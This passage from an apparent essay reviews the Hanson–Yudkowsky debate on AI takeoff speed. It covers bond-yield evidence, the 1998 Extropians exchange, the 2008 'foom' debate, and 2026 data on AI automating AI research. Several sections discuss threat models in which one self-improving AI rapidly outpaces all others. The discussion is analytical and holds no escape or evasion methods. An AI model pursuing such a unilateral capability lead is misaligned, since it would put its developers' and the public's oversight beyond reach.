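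*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) finds the same pattern in bond yields. Long-term yields fell around the time of 30 model releases between November 2022 and December 2025, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. On the simplest reading, each release either lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points or made investors less worried about extinction.

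Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations in which investors expect faster growth. The gains may go to wealthy people who save much of them in safe bonds, or growth may make government debt safer. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fall when a company releases a model it keeps under its own control, but rise when it releases one that anyone can download. That would make sense if investors cared about who receives the gains as well as how large they are.

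Bond yields are only a proxy for Hanson's r, since they leave out its reward for risk. Treating a 3% bond yield as r, with a discount rate of 3%, would imply that investors expect no growth. The gap between returns on bonds and other capital could also widen greatly. In a model by Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the riskless rate falls almost to zero. The extra return on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%, so Hanson's r would rise even as bond yields fell.

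Wachter and Wachter reach a milder version of the same result. They infer from technology companies' spending on AI that long-term growth will average about 7%, with a large risk of error. In their model, this raises the riskless rate by only half a percentage point and the extra return on shares by about three percentage points. Today's bond yields therefore do not rule out that investors expect fast growth. The return investors expect on shares and other risky capital would be a better test, but no market quotes it directly.

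### Spending on AI and gains from AI

AI's breadth is easier to measure. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects and counted how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

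That is a rapid gain in the kind of breadth Hanson asked for, but the index covers only work that people can deliver by computer. A client who gets a good result two times in five also needs someone to check which results are good, and that checking can become a bottleneck.

The effect on the economy is much smaller so far, and most of it comes from spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026) estimates that data centre construction has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% when combined with the accompanying stock market boom. He calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Building a data centre adds to GDP that year, whether or not anyone later profits from using it. In the essay's terms, the construction is saving, and the return is only what the finished centre helps to produce.

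In Hanson's slow mode, saving rises while the rate of return stays much the same. The AI investment boom may also be a race, with companies building early because they fear a rival will take the market. If so, investors could end up with ordinary returns even if AI proves extremely productive.

Gains from using AI should appear in output per hour of work. In American nonfarm businesses, this was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). That increase is at the low end of the range for the past two years, and growth of 30% a year would require one more than ten times as large. But the quarter ended before Anthropic released the model that scored 41.3%. The best models Anthropic compared it with scored about 21%, and many firms were still learning to use those.

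## From the 1998 exchange with Yudkowsky to the 2008 debate on sudden AI takeoff

In September 1998, six months after finishing the essay, Hanson organised a discussion of Vinge's idea on the Extropians list. He later put 15 of the messages on his website, beginning with one by the programmer Finney (1998). Earlier discussions had failed because people meant different things by "singularity", so Hanson wanted the list to examine a single claim by one person.

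In answers that Hanson forwarded, Vinge said he thought a "very hard takeoff" was the most likely outcome. He ranked no singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage very complex software. He gave no argument for this order, and Hanson complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

Eliezer Yudkowsky defended explosive growth in an argument with Hanson that lasted most of the month. He was a programmer designing a "seed AI", a program that would improve its own code, and he later helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

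### What to measure, and what to learn from

Hanson used "explosive growth" to mean a sudden, very rapid rise in world output. Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Human AI to superhuman* that he neither knew nor cared about that. He expected concrete events, such as the creation of a superintelligence with a billion times a human's raw power, which quantum computers and nanotechnology (building machines molecule by molecule) would make possible.

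In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) objected that "X times human power" has no clear meaning, since computers already did arithmetic X times faster than people. He proposed measuring intelligence by the income it can earn from solving real problems, and using economic growth rates to predict when things will happen. He said that anyone who rejected these measures had to suggest others.

A forecast needs a measure such as income, but income can lag well behind ability. Finney suggested that laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could adopt them. Hanson answered that this had always been true, and that the speed of adoption had long limited growth. The slow rise in productivity since AI became widely capable fits both remarks.

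They also disagreed about evidence. Hanson asked where the fast estimates came from, if not from other cases of growing intelligence. Yudkowsky had already answered in an earlier message, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". He reasoned that each gain in a seed AI's intelligence either enables another gain big enough to keep the process going or doesn't, so he expected progress to come in sudden jumps with bottlenecks between them. He thought evolution was a poor guide to a mind that improves itself, because evolution had improved humans from outside.

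Hanson drew three lessons from human history. People make the easy, valuable improvements first, which offsets their growing skill at making improvements. The whole economy improves together, rather than one creature improving by itself. Large, easy improvements are rare, so most growth comes from many small ones.

Yudkowsky pointed to the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe. Hanson replied on 10 September that cultures also improve themselves, by choosing what to teach the young. He added that growth rates have changed suddenly in the past but levels have not; the number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not multiply by a hundred in a few years.

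Yudkowsky's either-or argument omits steady growth, in which people and machines keep adding improvements at a roughly constant percentage rate. The industrial economy has grown this way for over a century. But Hanson's historical evidence includes no mind that could copy itself or rewrite its own code, so it can't rule out that such a mind would behave differently.

### EURISKO, Cyc and the number of insights

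Yudkowsky saw the history of AI as a few big successes among many useless failures. One success was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that searched for new problem-solving rules, including rules for finding rules. Hanson pointed out that Lenat himself had drawn the opposite lesson and moved on to Cyc, a project to enter everyday knowledge into a computer by hand, because he thought progress now depended on collecting a great many small pieces. Hanson added that if half a dozen insights explained most of AI, they would fit on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at AI as an expert.

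Another participant, John Clark, asked what would happen if AI needed a billion small insights but the rate of discovering them rose astronomically. Hanson replied that he would first have to hear why it should rise. Clark's question weakens the argument that progress will be slow if it requires many small insights. That requirement holds back a human profession, but it might not hold back a million fast AI researchers working in parallel.

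### Doublings that add up to four years

The closest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth that Hanson could find was a passage in Yudkowsky's web essay *Staring Into the Singularity*. Computer speed doubles every two years. Suppose computers as capable as humans take over the research. They need two years to double their speed, and then do the next two years' worth of thinking in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, and so on:

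2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

Speed becomes infinite at four years. After n doublings, 4 / 2^n years remain until that point, or about a day and a half after ten doublings and two minutes after twenty.

The result depends on every doubling needing the same amount of thought. If each needs 1.5 times as much as the one before, the calendar time per doubling falls by only a quarter each round, and the total is 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 years. If each needs twice as much, every doubling takes two years and growth is only exponential. A fixed delay would also rule out a mathematical singularity, but not a very fast takeoff. If building each new generation of chips took a month however fast the designers thought, speed would end up doubling once a month, or growing roughly 4,000-fold a year.

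Hanson's objections concern the first assumption. He was unsure whether the pace was supposed to depend on all human thinking or only on computer research. In his corrected copy of the message, Hanson wrote that the world's population had tripled since 1930 but doubling times had not shortened to match. He said they had not shortened in proportion to the number of computer researchers either, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He also doubted that having twice as many researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

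Damien Sullivan also objected that engineers already used computers to design faster computers, and that this feedback had produced exponential growth for years. He saw no reason why the next step should be explosive.

Yudkowsky replied the same day that the passage was an illustration of positive feedback, "not a technical argument in favor of it". He called the scenario implausible, because nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. But he also thought it was pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and better quality of thought. With as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could build a superhuman AI within five years, and the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

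Hanson answered that the argument was by far the most technical one about timing on Yudkowsky's website, and that Yudkowsky had to defend it against the objections if it was to serve as a lower bound on future growth. That seems right, because leaving out other sources of speed doesn't make a scenario a lower bound if one of its assumptions is very optimistic.

A week later, in *Professional intuitions*, Yudkowsky (1998) traced the dispute to their professions, since economists study limits and he studied what intelligence could do. Each thought the burden of proof lay with the other. Hanson still wanted an argument about rates of change, and Yudkowsky asked why beings with the will and the technology to turn the planet into a computer would "go slowly just to obey some equation derived from agriculture".

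### Would one project leave the rest behind?

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, and again in a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. MIRI published both in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. They again argued about small versus large insights and the value of analogies, but the main question was now whether the jump would be local. Yudkowsky expected one AI to improve within weeks or hours until it was far more capable than anything else, which he called "foom". Hanson also expected very fast growth, but spread across many AIs, their owners and the economy around them.

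Hanson had raised this point in 1998, but he analysed it properly in 2008. He imagined a company called UberTool that improves a set of tools, uses them to improve the same tools further, and keeps everything secret until it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought even a look at modern software would hardly have helped the team, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community.

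Hanson then listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap is wider when competitors' resources differ greatly or a design depends on a few crucial choices. Leaked information, shared standards and dependence on other firms narrow it. Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its own improvement. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

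Whether AI projects could share their gains therefore mattered a great deal. Yudkowsky thought it would be very hard for AIs with different designs to exchange knowledge or improvements. Hanson replied that new technologies start in many incompatible forms and then converge on a few, which makes sharing easier.

Brain emulations, which are detailed scans of human brains run as software, also became more important. Participants had discussed such "uploads" in 1998, but Hanson had set them aside to concentrate on Vinge. By 2008 he considered emulations slightly more likely than hand-written AI to arrive first. They would give the economy a vast supply of workers without anyone having to discover how intelligence works.

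In UberTool, as in the essay, Hanson asks what would have to be true for one technology to have so large an effect, and his point about firms that need each other's inputs resembles the essay's bottlenecks. Hanson wrote all three, so these similarities are not evidence that the essay shaped the debate. The documented link is to his other work. In September 1998 he referred Yudkowsky to his paper on growth eras, and the opening posts of the 2008 debate cite his June 2008 blog posts on innovation and past transitions.

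### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky's sharpest criticism of the growth-era forecast came in a later post, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. Taking the "outside view" means predicting a case from the record of similar cases and ignoring its details. This works well for a student who plans to finish an essay ten days early but has always finished one day before the deadline, because there are many earlier essays and the next one is as similar to them as they are to each other.

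The rise of farming and a self-improving AI are not similar in this way. Hanson could compare AI with farming and industry, Yudkowsky could compare it with the origin of life, and a sceptic could compare it with failed prophecies of the apocalypse. Each gives a different forecast, and nobody can tell in advance which is right. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis" and preferred to reason about causes, even if that gave only vague predictions.

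In the comments, Hanson said it was unfair to describe him as trying to end the argument with one projection, when he had spent years on the details. He saw a continuum between the two views. He cared about which abstractions people used and how well those had worked before. He trusted abstractions that economists had tested widely more than "intelligence" and "self-improving", which had no comparable record.

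The criticism succeeds against Hanson's precise forecast, which rests on only a few past transitions. It is weaker against his method, because causal reasoning also depends on general concepts, and a person can choose new concepts to fit a desired conclusion as easily as they can choose a reference class.

### An economic case for foom?

In the essay, Hanson had asked anyone who expected an exception to explain it in standard economic terms. Yudkowsky's fullest attempt is *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report reprinted in the book of the debate. It focuses on the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much extra thinking an AI gains by using its thinking to improve its own hardware or algorithms. An intelligence explosion would continue if these returns were high enough and die out if they were low. Yudkowsky looks for evidence in human evolution, chess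 programs and the history of computer chips, and expects better algorithms to matter most.

This is an economic question, and a more precise one than anything Yudkowsky offered in 1998. The report proposes writing down the return curves as the next step, so that people can check them against history, but it doesn't estimate a model itself. It also leaves out the essay's main concern, the return on the marginal project across the whole economy. Yudkowsky could reply that an AI far ahead of everyone else wouldn't need the economy's other projects, but that assumes the local jump he was trying to establish. The economists who have since modelled automated AI research come closer to what Hanson asked for.

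### Scoring the debate

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, compares the debate with what had happened since. It takes predictions only from the book, to avoid picking favourable quotations, and considers only questions on which strong evidence had arrived. On each question, the winner is the person whose followers would have been less surprised.

| Question | Verdict in 2023 | Dissent in the comments |
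|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no | – |
| Will AI or brain emulation come first? | Yudkowsky, who said AI | – |
| Can AIs easily share what they learn? | Hanson, who said yes | Developers mostly retrain from scratch |
| Do improvements spread between projects? | Hanson, who said yes | The post may misread Yudkowsky's claim |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson, who doubted it | Today's methods would have achieved much on 2008 hardware |
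| Does AI need accumulated human knowledge? | Unclear | One commenter gives this to Hanson |
| Will a few big insights be enough? | Unclear, leaning to Hanson | GPT-4 is mostly a simple design with more computing power |

The post concludes that Hanson did "a little better". Yudkowsky was most wrong about computing power, as he had thought a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. The strongest point in his favor is that simple, general systems such as GPT-3 work across many subjects. Yudkowsky has said that Hanson did not expect this and that reality went even further in Yudkowsky's direction than he had predicted. The post finds no clear version of that prediction in the book. But one commenter argues that Hanson's admiration for Cyc implied that each skill would need custom engineering, which would have made deep learning's success very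 surprising.

Who was right about Cyc depends on how the question is worded. Lenat and Hanson were right that AI needed an enormous amount of knowledge, but wrong to expect people to enter it by hand. Language models absorb it from text with a fairly simple learning method, so each side was half right. None of the seven questions is about foom itself, so a narrow lead on them is weak evidence about whether foom will happen.

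### What 2026 adds

AI now does part of the research that improves AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The rapid rise favours Yudkowsky, whose argument always depended on AI taking over this work. But the tasks agents fail at can hold up the rest, which favours Hanson. The cost also favours him. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that it reaches $23,000 a day for some researchers, which would be too expensive for an AI project in a basement.

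The evaluation group METR measures the task length, in skilled human time, at which a model fails half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, and reaches up to 27 hours for public models. The steady doubling looks more like Hanson's accumulating improvements than a sudden jump. But Yudkowsky wrote in 1998 that he expected "a long period while we add more computers" before the breakthrough, so a smooth curve so far doesn't refute him. The longest times also come from tasks with checkable answers. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when models had to design new evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

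The most direct evidence of feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop that contribution from growing. This favours Yudkowsky more than any other finding here. In his illustration, the pace also doubles after the first round. But a single estimate can't show whether the next doubling of the pace will come sooner, which is the question that matters. Outsiders also can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

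The evidence on sharing between projects favours Hanson, because no developer has kept its improvements to itself for long. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that on 3 December the best model anyone could download, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual gap at a little over four months.

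A three-month gap is small only while progress continues at its present speed. At METR's doubling time, the leader's models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as a rival's models can handle if the rival is 93 days behind. If a takeoff lasted days or weeks, as Yudkowsky expected, a three-month lead would let one project finish before anyone else started. The gap is measured between released models, so it leaves out any models the leading companies use only internally.

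Neither man has adopted the other's position. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title Aaronson (2026) calls self-explanatory. The title is a claim about the outcome of superintelligence rather than the speed of its arrival, so a slower takeoff would not by itself refute it. Hanson has continued to forecast a new growth era. In a restatement quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects a transition lasting about a decade, after which the world economy may double every few months or faster. He now expects this transition within "the next few centuries", a much longer horizon than the fifty years in his June 1998 message.
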